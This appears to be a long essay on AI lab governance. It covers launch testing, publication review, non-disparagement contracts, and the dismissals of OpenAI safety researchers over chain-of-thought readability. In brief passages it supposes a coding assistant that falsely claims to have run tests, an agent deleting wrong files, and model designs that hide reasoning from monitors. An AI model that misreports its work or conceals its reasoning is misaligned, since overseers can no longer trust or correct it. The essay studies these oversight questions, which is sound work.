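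The decision also illustrates a third option between release and delay, which was available only because the company had spent a long time building classifiers and had its safeguards ready. Otherwise it would have had to wait. Anthropic now says that if the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed it. This saves effort, but doing less research could leave the company less prepared for the next threshold, whose safeguards may not exist yet.

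Critics objected to other parts of the decision. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that in 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Its 2025 policy had capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and referred to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release.

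These objections are fair, but they are more about what Anthropic had promised than whether the safeguards suited the model. I think the company chose the safeguards well. If the model was less dangerous than Anthropic feared, some users had harmless requests blocked, but underestimating the danger could have helped somebody make a weapon.

### Fifteen days of tests and ten days to launch

Suppose a lab has announced that it will launch a model in 10 working days, but its testers report that they need 15. Automated tests will take five days, outside experts will take seven, and writing and reviewing the results will take three. Nobody has yet found anything wrong with the model.

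The lab has at least five options:

| Option | Who may choose it | Record that would show the choice was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the launch | Chief executive; OpenAI's board committee can force a delay, and Anthropic's RSO can withhold approval | The testers' estimate, the new date and time set aside to fix problems |
| Run both sets of tests at once | Head of testing | The original plan, and confirmation from the experts that they didn't need the automated results first |
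| Launch on time for a few customers | Chief executive or delegate at OpenAI; chief executive with the RSO's approval at Anthropic | Who gets access, why they are low-risk, and which results must arrive before anyone else does |
| Launch on time with stricter safeguards | The same people | Tests of those safeguards, completed before launch |
| Shorten the tests and launch fully | The same people, though a shorter set may break the lab's own policy | Each test dropped, the testers' advice in their own words, and the name of whoever accepted the risk |

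Running the tests at the same time takes seven days and review takes three, which fills the 10 days available and leaves no time to act on a bad result. If the experts find a serious problem on the seventh day, the lab will have to postpone anyway, or someone will be under great pressure to explain the problem away. This option works only if the chief executive agrees beforehand, in writing, that the date can move.

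Shortening a model's tests can raise the risk of missing a dangerous behaviour by more than one might expect from the days saved. For example, a lab might cut its automated tests from five days to two. If the tests cover 600 long sessions a day and the behaviour appears in one session in 1,000, the chance that they miss it rises from about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) to 30% (0.999¹²⁰⁰).

Whether a lab breaches its policy by cutting tests depends partly on which tests it cuts. OpenAI's framework requires every covered model to go through the automated evaluations before deployment, so skipping them would be a breach. The experts' work is a deep dive, which the SAG can recommend, but the chief executive can launch the model without it. Anthropic's RSP has no fixed list of tests. It requires the company to publish a risk analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it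 has already analysed, but a thin analysis might satisfy that rule.

I would postpone the launch of most models, since five working days is little compared with the six weeks that Anthropic chose to give up in November. A limited launch is reasonable if the unfinished tests concern misuse by strangers and the lab knows the first customers well. It is a poor choice if they concern the model's own behaviour, because a model can act recklessly even when the customer is trustworthy. Stricter safeguards have a similar limit, since a filter that blocks questions about pathogens won't stop an agent from deleting the wrong files.

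The lab should also check whether its own staff are already using the model. If they are, postponing the release does little to reduce the risk from internal use, and the lab may have reason to limit what staff can do with the model until testing is finished.

Whoever decides on the launch should write down their reasons before the results arrive, because a lucky outcome can make a careless decision look wise. They should also name in advance the result that would make the lab withdraw the model and the engineer who would switch it off. The testers should finish all 15 days of work even if the launch has already happened, and send the results to the person who approved it.

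## Reviewing research before publication

Publication review is the approval researchers need before they share a paper, code or results outside the lab. They usually want to share what they have learned from a model, whether or not the lab releases it. Albergotti (2024) reports in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* that technology companies for years attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT came out, the leading AI companies began asking staff to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Strict review can therefore deny researchers one of the things they joined for.

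### Four reasons to refuse a paper

A lab may worry that publishing a paper will enable misuse, reveal trade secrets, create legal exposure or damage its reputation. Different kinds of experts need to assess each of these risks, and each has its own remedy short of refusing publication.

| Concern | What the reviewer asks | Who can judge | Remedy short of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Would the details help someone do serious harm? | Specialists in that danger | Leave out the method, or wait until defenders have acted |
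| Trade secrets | Would a rival learn something it could not easily work out? | Senior researchers from another team | Remove the details, or delay for a fixed time |
| Legal exposure | Does the paper reveal personal data or break a contract? | Lawyers | Change the data or the wording |
| Reputation | Will the result embarrass the company or annoy a partner? | Communications staff | Prepare a public reply |

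The first three reasons can justify withholding a true result. Reputation is a much weaker reason, because customers or regulators may need to know about an embarrassing result.

When one reviewer weighs several concerns at once, the author can't tell which of them mattered. Suppose a paper shows that a lab's chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English. The reviewer objects that the test questions could help people misuse the model. The author removes them, and the reviewer then objects that the paper reveals too much about the training data. Both objections are plausible, so neither the author nor an auditor can prove that the reviewer was really worried about bad publicity.

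The concerns sometimes overlap. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express about outside assessors and their right to publish, reports that information a lab treats as valuable property can also help people judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Separate reviewers can't remove that overlap, but each would have to say which words they object to and why.

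### Steps and choices

A workable review could go like this:

1. When a project begins, the author tells the reviewers what question it asks, and they name any of the four concerns that might apply.
2. The author submits the draft with its code and data, and gives the deadline she hopes to meet.
3. A separate reviewer considers each concern, all at the same time.
4. Within ten working days, each reviewer approves the draft or lists the passages at issue, the harm expected and the smallest change that would prevent it.
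5. A named research leader decides, and gives the author written reasons and a date for reconsidering any refusal.
6. The author may appeal to a panel of scientists from other teams, with nobody on it who is responsible for the product or its publicity.

Requiring several people to approve a paper can block many papers even when each person is lenient. If four people each approve 90% of papers, independently of one another, only about 66% get through (0.9⁴). It is better to let communications staff read and comment on a paper without requiring their approval.

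A reviewer can also stop a paper by not responding before the conference deadline. If a reviewer checking for trade secrets, legal exposure or reputational harm doesn't respond within the ten days, the lab could count that as approval. A late misuse review should go to a more senior person, because the lab can't take back a dangerous method after publishing it.

Lawyers may object to putting the reasons for a review decision in writing, because a court could later obtain a memo that describes a finding as damaging. But without written reasons, an appeal panel would have nothing to examine.

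### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in a paper in February 2019, but at first released only a small version. Staff feared that people would use the full version to post large amounts of fake text online. The company planned to release larger versions gradually while it watched for misuse. It released the largest that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

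OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 was a partial success, according to Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. A few research groups followed OpenAI's example and held back similar models, but others released models much like GPT-2, which left less reason to wait. The lack of misuse could mean either that the caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

It helps reviewers to consider publishing a paper separately from releasing its model. OpenAI took this separation further in 2020 with GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2. It published a paper but let people use the model only through an online service, where it could set rules and watch for violations. GPT-3 was also harder to copy than GPT-2, so OpenAI's control lasted longer.

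### What Shevlane found

Shevlane studied how concern about risk becomes part of the rules for sharing AI research by comparing the two OpenAI releases with the ethics review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Between 2019 and 2021 he held 42 interviews, most about an hour long, with 37 people from universities and company labs. He also collected thousands of tweets, along with blog posts and other public documents, and sorted the material by theme.

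The thesis's interviewees were not a random sample. Most of the researchers the interviewer emailed never replied, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Some seemed to treat him almost as a journalist and became defensive. He had little access to decisions inside the labs, so the thesis can't show how often they block papers. It is better evidence of how reviewers' powers affect what they worry about.

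NeurIPS began reviewing papers on ethical grounds in 2020 and required authors to discuss how their work might affect society. Shevlane reports that in a year with nearly 2,000 accepted papers, reviewers flagged 13 and the conference rejected four of those. He argues that rejection was too strong a response to distant dangers. A single paper usually adds only a little to a dangerous capability, and neither its author nor the reviewer can know who will build on it.

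Reviewers therefore turned to what authors could fix, such as the treatment of research subjects or the wording of a paragraph. One paper used AI to reconstruct a full medical scan from a quick one, and its authors had to add a warning that doctors should not rely on the method without further study. Another paper repeated a reviewer's warning almost word for word. Developers had no duty to read or follow such warnings.

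Shevlane thinks the process distorted people's view of the risk by making more than 99% of papers look harmless. Yet 36% of the AI researchers in a 2022 survey he cites found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war.

A lab's own reviewers have more options than a conference, since the lab can withhold a model or limit who uses it. But if reviewers can only edit papers, they will probably gradually limit themselves to the same small corrections.

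### Google's "sensitive topics" and the Gebru dispute

In 2020 Google added a review for "sensitive topics". Reuters reported in December of that year, based on internal documents and interviews, that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. A senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on content recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

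The best-known dispute that year concerned Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. With colleagues inside and outside the company, she had written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from training data. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't tell her, she would agree a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her.

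Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, responded for the company in an email to staff. He wrote that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was sent for review a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues objected that Google often approved papers that late. One of them, Nicolas Le Roux, wrote that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of their literature review.

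Dean may have been right about the missing research, but an author can add citations in a day or two, so the omission is a poor reason to withdraw a paper. Removing the employees' names would have left the omission in place and only distanced Google from the conclusions. The paper appeared at a conference in March 2021. By then, according to Reuters, Google had told staff that it would change how it reviewed research.

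### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

Competition soon gave Google a stronger reason to delay publishing research. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* describes a 2023 policy, first reported by the Washington Post, under which staff would release AI papers only after Google had a chance to use the findings in its products. Sutskever, then still at OpenAI, said that year that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely, because sufficiently powerful AI would be too potent to give away.

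In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one current researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind most modern language models.

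DeepMind replied that the rules keep staff from wasting effort by making clear early on what they can publish. It also said it still published hundreds of papers a year, according to a summary by the blogger Joshua Berkowitz. The first argument is good if the early answer comes with a reason. The second is weak because reviewers can stop two important papers in a year when hundreds of harmless ones appear.

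An embargo with an end date is easier to defend than an indefinite refusal to publish. If rivals are only a few months behind, a six-month embargo could protect a new method for most of the time it gives the lab a commercial advantage. The same delay would be far too long for a paper reporting a danger in a product that people already use. The effects of an embargo policy depend heavily on who decides which papers are "strategic".

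Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the newspaper's sources also described reviewers holding back papers that exposed weaknesses in Google's or OpenAI's models. One paper rated Google's Gemini below GPT-4, and another described security flaws in ChatGPT, according to El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*. The stated worry about the second paper was that it would look like a hostile act against OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind replied that the company doesn't block security research but gives other companies time to fix flaws before publishing. An assessor could check this by asking when DeepMind told OpenAI about the flaws and when the paper came out.

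### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had grown more guarded about research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two employees had quit over it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, who went to METR, wrote in a parting internal message that the economic research team was more or less working as the company's advocacy arm. The team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control.

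CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) reports that OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* also describes an internal memo in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, as a company that puts AI into the world, should build solutions as well as raise problems. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it would be harmful as a test for papers. An economist who can measure job losses may have no remedy to offer, and the measurement is useful without one.

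OpenAI has since published some unwelcome findings. Its economists estimated that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* lists layoffs among the team's subjects. These examples are decent evidence against a blanket ban, but they don't settle the 2025 complaint because readers can't see what the team left out. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* also matches the tone of Kwon's memo, presenting the change in work as "a force we can shape".

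### Papers that nobody proposes

Publication review may have its largest effect before anyone submits a paper. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, helped write several versions of its publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable, but he left in October 2024 because they had become too much for him. He wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish on the risks of highly capable AI, and said communications staff had growing influence (Fortune (2024)).

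Even without a formal rule, staff can learn what to avoid by watching what happens to others. When Brundage left OpenAI, Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person there to have trouble over research. In 2023 Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for a paper she co-wrote outside the company that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's.

This makes the approval rate a misleading measure. Suppose researchers submit 100 critical papers in one year and the reviewers approve 50. The next year, expecting trouble, researchers submit only the 40 safest, and the reviewers approve 36. The approval rate rises from 50% to 90%, but the number of critical papers published falls by more than a quarter.

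Research can go unpublished for reasons other than review. Writing a paper takes weeks, and a lab may reward people more for improving a product. French-Owen wrote that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished, but that alone doesn't show that reviewers blocked it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why labs might hoard safety work, includes reputation among the possible motives.

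The witnesses are also unrepresentative. People who leave are often the most frustrated, while those who stay may never have wanted to study a forbidden topic. Contracts can keep both groups quiet. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some British staff of Google DeepMind signed a lifetime ban on criticism.

A lab could still get some evidence from an anonymous survey asking researchers whether they had dropped an idea in the past year because they expected a refusal, and which of the four concerns they had in mind. The lab could also test its reviewers by giving half of them a summary with a favourable result and the other half the same summary with the result reversed. If the second group refuses publication more often, the result is affecting the reviewers' decisions.

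### A dangerous result and an embarrassing one

No frontier lab appears to publish its full rules for reviewing papers, so in 2026 outsiders have to judge mostly from the labs' decisions. In the clearest recent case, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates.

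This division is sensible because system owners learn that they should move to newer standards, while attackers get little help. Anthropic had also recently published papers on another branch of cryptography, so it was not treating the whole subject as secret. A lab can withhold a paper and still continue the research. The National Security Agency reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, but they appear to be continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

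Now suppose that two papers reach a lab's reviewers in the same week. The first shows how an unreleased model can break a form of encryption that banks use. The second shows that, in 4% of tasks, the lab's coding assistant claims to have run tests that it never ran. A fair process would treat them differently:

| | Broken encryption | False claims about tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Misuse reviewers, with an outside cryptographer | A research leader, after colleagues check the method |
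| Who hears first | The government and the people who can replace the encryption | The product team and communications staff |
| What the lab may withhold | The method and, for a time, the target | Customers' data |
| When the delay ends | When defenders have acted, with a fresh decision every three months | After ten working days |

The lab could misuse the first column to suppress the second paper by arguing that the 4% figure would help attackers. Reviewers who make this argument should have to describe the attack. They should also say whether they would object to the same paper if it were about a rival's assistant or had found no false claims.

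The researcher who wrote the encryption paper has done important work and may have nothing to show for it outside the company. The lab should let her internal report count towards promotion as a published paper would. Otherwise, other researchers have a good reason to choose safe subjects over dangerous ones.

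## Confidentiality, non-disparagement and contact with outsiders

A researcher whose lab won't publish her paper may still want to discuss its subject with outside experts while she works there, or with anyone after she leaves. Her contract can include a duty of confidentiality, which forbids her to reveal certain information, and a non-disparagement clause, which forbids her to criticise the lab even if she reveals nothing confidential.

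| What a former researcher says | Breaks a duty of confidentiality? | Breaks a non-disparagement clause? |
|---|---|---|
| "The company releases models too fast" | No | Yes |
| "Its next model uses this design, which is excellent" | Yes | No |
| "It cut the tests of its last model from five days to two" | Perhaps | Yes |

Confidentiality clauses protect information that loses value or becomes dangerous when too many people know it, such as a model's design, an unpatched security flaw or customers' data. Non-disparagement clauses protect the company's reputation, and can be fair when two parties settle a dispute and each promises to stop attacking the other. They are much harder to justify in a frontier lab's standard contract, because staff know more about the risks than outsiders do and the clauses cover true statements as well as false ones.

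The third statement is the difficult one because a fact can be both embarrassing and secret. The evaluator METR often faces this problem because it sees unreleased models and comments publicly on the labs that own them. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff may say that a lab's safety framework lacks some component METR recommends. Except in official statements, they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no lab is close to a certain capability, because a listener who knows that METR tests unreleased models could learn something about those models.

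Anthropic sets a similar limit for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. They may not disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreements never expired, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*.

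OpenAI backed down on 23 May. It told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports one exception, for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. Some former staff may therefore still be barred from criticising the company, probably including senior people who could bargain for a mutual promise.

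Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known that the provision existed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees*. If so, the company's standard paperwork put people's savings at risk without its chief executive knowing. An assessor should ask for every template that restricts what staff may say, including exit agreements and equity plans, because the restriction may not be in the employment contract.

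OpenAI said it had never taken vested equity from anyone. But Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Kokotajlo, a former researcher, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company. Engadget also mentions a former employee, possibly the same one, who reported losing equity worth several times their family's net worth by refusing to sign. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because people had to decide whether to sign before they could know that OpenAI would not carry out its threat to take vested equity.

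The following month, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. As Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, they asked AI companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism. They called confidentiality agreements too broad, but accepted that companies could keep protecting trade secrets.

### Anthropic's commitment

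Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could say they had signed them.

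In its RSP, Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage staff, former staff or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offers an agreement with such a clause, people must remain free to raise those concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. Being able to reveal the clause matters because outsiders who hear no complaints from a lab's former staff need to know whether those people are satisfied or contractually barred from criticizing the lab.

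The promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) covers only safety concerns, so the company could still ask someone not to criticise its pay or its choice of customers. The board can also amend the RSP, so a former employee would be better protected if her own contract contained the same promise.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said that in principle she was not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life. IBTimes UK reports that Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned that month, posted the non-disparagement clause the same day. The clause was in a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, so people may have signed it thinking they were promising only to keep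 secrets. Kirsch objected that it had no exemption for protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that employers cannot legally punish workers for making. He says he raised this formally in September and nothing changed.

Other British staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion of it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". According to NDTV, one employee told the Washington Post that workers' warnings are often the only way the public learns of harm from AI.

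On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires. The change leaves staff in different positions:

| | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Hired on the new terms | May not disparage Google | Free to criticise |
| Hired on the old terms | May not disparage Google | Clause still in the contract, but Google says it won't enforce it |

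Staff want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts as well, but Google did not say in its statement whether it would. If Google does not intend to enforce the clause, it would lose almost nothing by sending each person a signed release. An executive's assurance protects them less, since a later executive may take a different view.

### Why a doubtful clause still works

British law already voids a contract term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. One DeepMind employee doubted that Google could enforce the lifetime ban and concluded that it was meant "to basically intimidate people". Google may not have intended this, and the clause may have come from an old template, but the effect on a cautious employee is much the same.

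An engineer might think there is a 5% chance that the company would sue her for speaking out, and that defending the case would cost £200,000 even if she won. Her expected cost is £10,000 (0.05 × £200,000), and she gains nothing personally by speaking. If she also sees a 2% chance of losing £2 million in equity, the expected cost rises by £40,000. She may sensibly keep quiet because of a clause that she would probably defeat in court.

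An employee may be unsure whether the law protects what she wants to say. Liguori objected to military work that may be lawful, so a court might not treat her criticism as a protected disclosure. As long as employees stay quiet, no court will hear a case that could settle the question.

Liguori and Kirsch spoke despite the clause. It probably has more effect on people who have milder worries or hope to work in the industry again. An assessor would especially want to hear from these people, because they are less likely to have a quarrel with the company than people who resign in protest.

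### The dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

Confidentiality rules can also silence staff who can't tell what the rules forbid. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information.

All three had worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. People can read these steps to catch misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, with Wang among its co-authors, arguing that companies should preserve this ability. By 2026 some workers at AI companies were discussing designs for models that would reason for longer while writing less down. Whether people can read a model's reasoning matters for safety, but it depends on the model's design, which is among a lab's most valuable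 secrets.

Most of the timeline comes from a Wall Street Journal report reprinted as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, drafts a proposal that companies avoid less readable designs. Balesni posts a link to it in an OpenAI channel with two dozen staff. |
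| By August | Balesni and colleagues write a similar proposal. He says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI lets METR investigate the Hugging Face breach, with Korbak as the main technical contact. METR brings in Greenblatt, and Korbak talks to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the private messaging app Signal. |
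| 1 September | The Information reports that OpenAI's model Astra uses a new technique that reveals less of its thinking. |
| Later in September | OpenAI investigates the leak. Its security staff ask the three to unlock their personal phones and find that some had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. |
| A week later | OpenAI calls the three into simultaneous meetings and dismisses them. |
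| 8 October | The three publish a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. |
| 9 October | OpenAI defends the dismissals in public. |

OpenAI said in a statement printed by Financial Express that the three fired employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

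The researchers describe three different conversations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He later told the Journal, more specifically, that the complaint concerned "unsanctioned channels". Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

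Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked IT nearly a year earlier to remove it, but the executive's inbox still appeared with her own on her phone. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT again to remove her access.

All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, their letter also denies that they were The Information's source and says they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Greenblatt also denies leaking to The Information.

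The two sides agree on some of the facts. Korbak had an official role in the METR investigation, and he used Signal, which OpenAI says it had not approved. OpenAI also says it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. The company even endorsed the letter's recommendations, which were to bring in outside assessors, keep models' reasoning readable and let safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. The disputed points are narrower, and documents could settle most of them:

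| Point | OpenAI | The researchers | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the rules clear? | Yes | Staff were working out procedures during an unprecedented investigation | The policies in force that summer |
| Were the contacts with Greenblatt allowed? | Signal was not approved, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals | Balesni had permission, and Korbak's job required contact | Any written permission, and the channels it covered |
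| What did Wang do wrong? | Not the access itself | One accidental opening, which she reported | The email logs and her requests to IT |
| What else was there? | A further breach of trust | They never received a written explanation | The investigation's findings on each person |

OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't publish. It generally keeps employment matters private, and leaking a model's design would be serious. But it could publish the policies it calls clear, since their text would reveal nothing about any of the three. OpenAI's case against Korbak and Balesni would be much stronger if those policies listed approved channels and left out Signal, but it would be hard to defend calling them clear if they only told staff to be careful with sensitive information.

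The researchers' complaint about procedure is better supported than their theory about motive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post Korbak wrote before his dismissal, saying that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. That is some evidence that the company tolerated open criticism. But outsiders could not tell from the dismissal of three prominent critics at once, without written reasons, whether the grounds were genuine or a pretext.

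The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to work less with METR. That had not happened by late October, when the company described a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The effect on staff is harder to measure. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. He is not a neutral source, but the claim is plausible, because staff who don't know which act led to the three dismissals will avoid anything that might have.

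An earlier dispute at OpenAI was also largely about what staff may show to researchers outside the company. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what information. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* gives Aschenbrenner's account, in which the main official reason was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He also says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written a memo about security.

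### When a lab suspects a leak

A lab has to be able to investigate leaks, and it can do so without frightening everyone who talks to outsiders. A fair order would be:

1. Write down what leaked and list everyone who knew it, before examining anyone in particular.
2. Search the company's own systems.
3. Ask for a personal phone only if that search gives a reason, with a written request that names the contact and the dates. Someone outside the person's management line should look, and only at those messages.
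4. If the danger is urgent, suspend the person's access on full pay.
5. Give the person written findings that cite the rule, and hear their answer before deciding.

For some safety staff, outside contacts are part of the job, so a leak investigation should not start with whoever has the most. A search also tends to turn up breaches unrelated to the leak. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If half of a lab's staff used them against its rules, a search of three phones chosen at random would find at least one user seven times in eight (1 − 0.5³). Before punishing that person, the lab should check how it treats the same breach by staff who are not suspected of leaking.

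### A rule for talking to outside experts

The three asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Mowshowitz called clear and good rules on this a key early test of the company's intentions. Such rules need to cover at least approved channels, topics, records and the treatment of honest mistakes.

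A lab's rule on contact with outsiders should specify which outside organisations staff may talk to without asking, which apps they may use, and whether messages may disappear. Anthropic, for example, encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If the approved channel is slow or outsiders can't join it, staff will go back to Signal, so the lab could provide an encrypted app that keeps a copy of messages.

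**Topics.** Three lists would cover most conversations:

| Discuss freely | Ask a named person first | Do not discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Published work; general opinions about risk, including criticism of the lab | Unpublished test results; incidents; proposals based on internal work | Model weights; customer data; legal advice; how an unreleased model's design works |

The last item, model architecture, will cause the most trouble. Anthropic also excludes it from what staff may share with METR, because a leak could do harm. But Balesni was concerned that a new architecture might hide a model's reasoning. Under a strict ban, a lab's most serious safety problem could stay secret because it counts as a design detail.

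One solution is to let researchers disclose a design's effect but not how it works. With permission, a researcher could tell an approved expert that people can read less of a new model's reasoning than of the previous model's. This would still give a rival some information, which is a reason to require permission. The person named to decide should have to answer within two working days, and the researcher should be able to appeal a refusal to the board's safety committee.

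Staff also need help applying the lists. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and puts the level at the start of document and chat channel names, so nobody has to remember it. Its policy warns against easy mistakes, such as naming a secret project in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room display. In one-to-one training, new staff practise answering awkward questions.

A researcher could keep a one-line note of the date, person and subject of each substantive conversation with an outsider, and a copy of any document she sends. A saved copy of what Balesni sent to Greenblatt could show whether Balesni had removed the secrets. Disappearing messages protect people if someone steals a phone, but they destroy evidence that could clear the sender.

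Records can also deter people from speaking openly. A researcher is unlikely to tell an evaluator that her manager ignored a warning if the manager can read the log. Someone outside the research teams should therefore keep the log, and managers should have to give a reason to see an entry. The lab should exempt private interviews with approved evaluators from logging. METR has asked developers to allow such interviews, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

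OpenAI says it will continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but staff can't rely on that unless they know what counts as one. A mistake could count if the person had reason to think the action was allowed, reported it within a day of noticing the problem and hid nothing. The company would usually respond with a correction and perhaps more training. It could still dismiss someone for deliberate disclosure, concealment or a repeated breach after a written warning.

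Under that rule, Wang's case would depend on how often she opened the inbox, when she asked IT to remove it and when she reported the message. If her account is right, IT also made a mistake, which the lab should correct too. METR logs slips and near-misses and reviews them, which helps it find causes like this before they do more damage.

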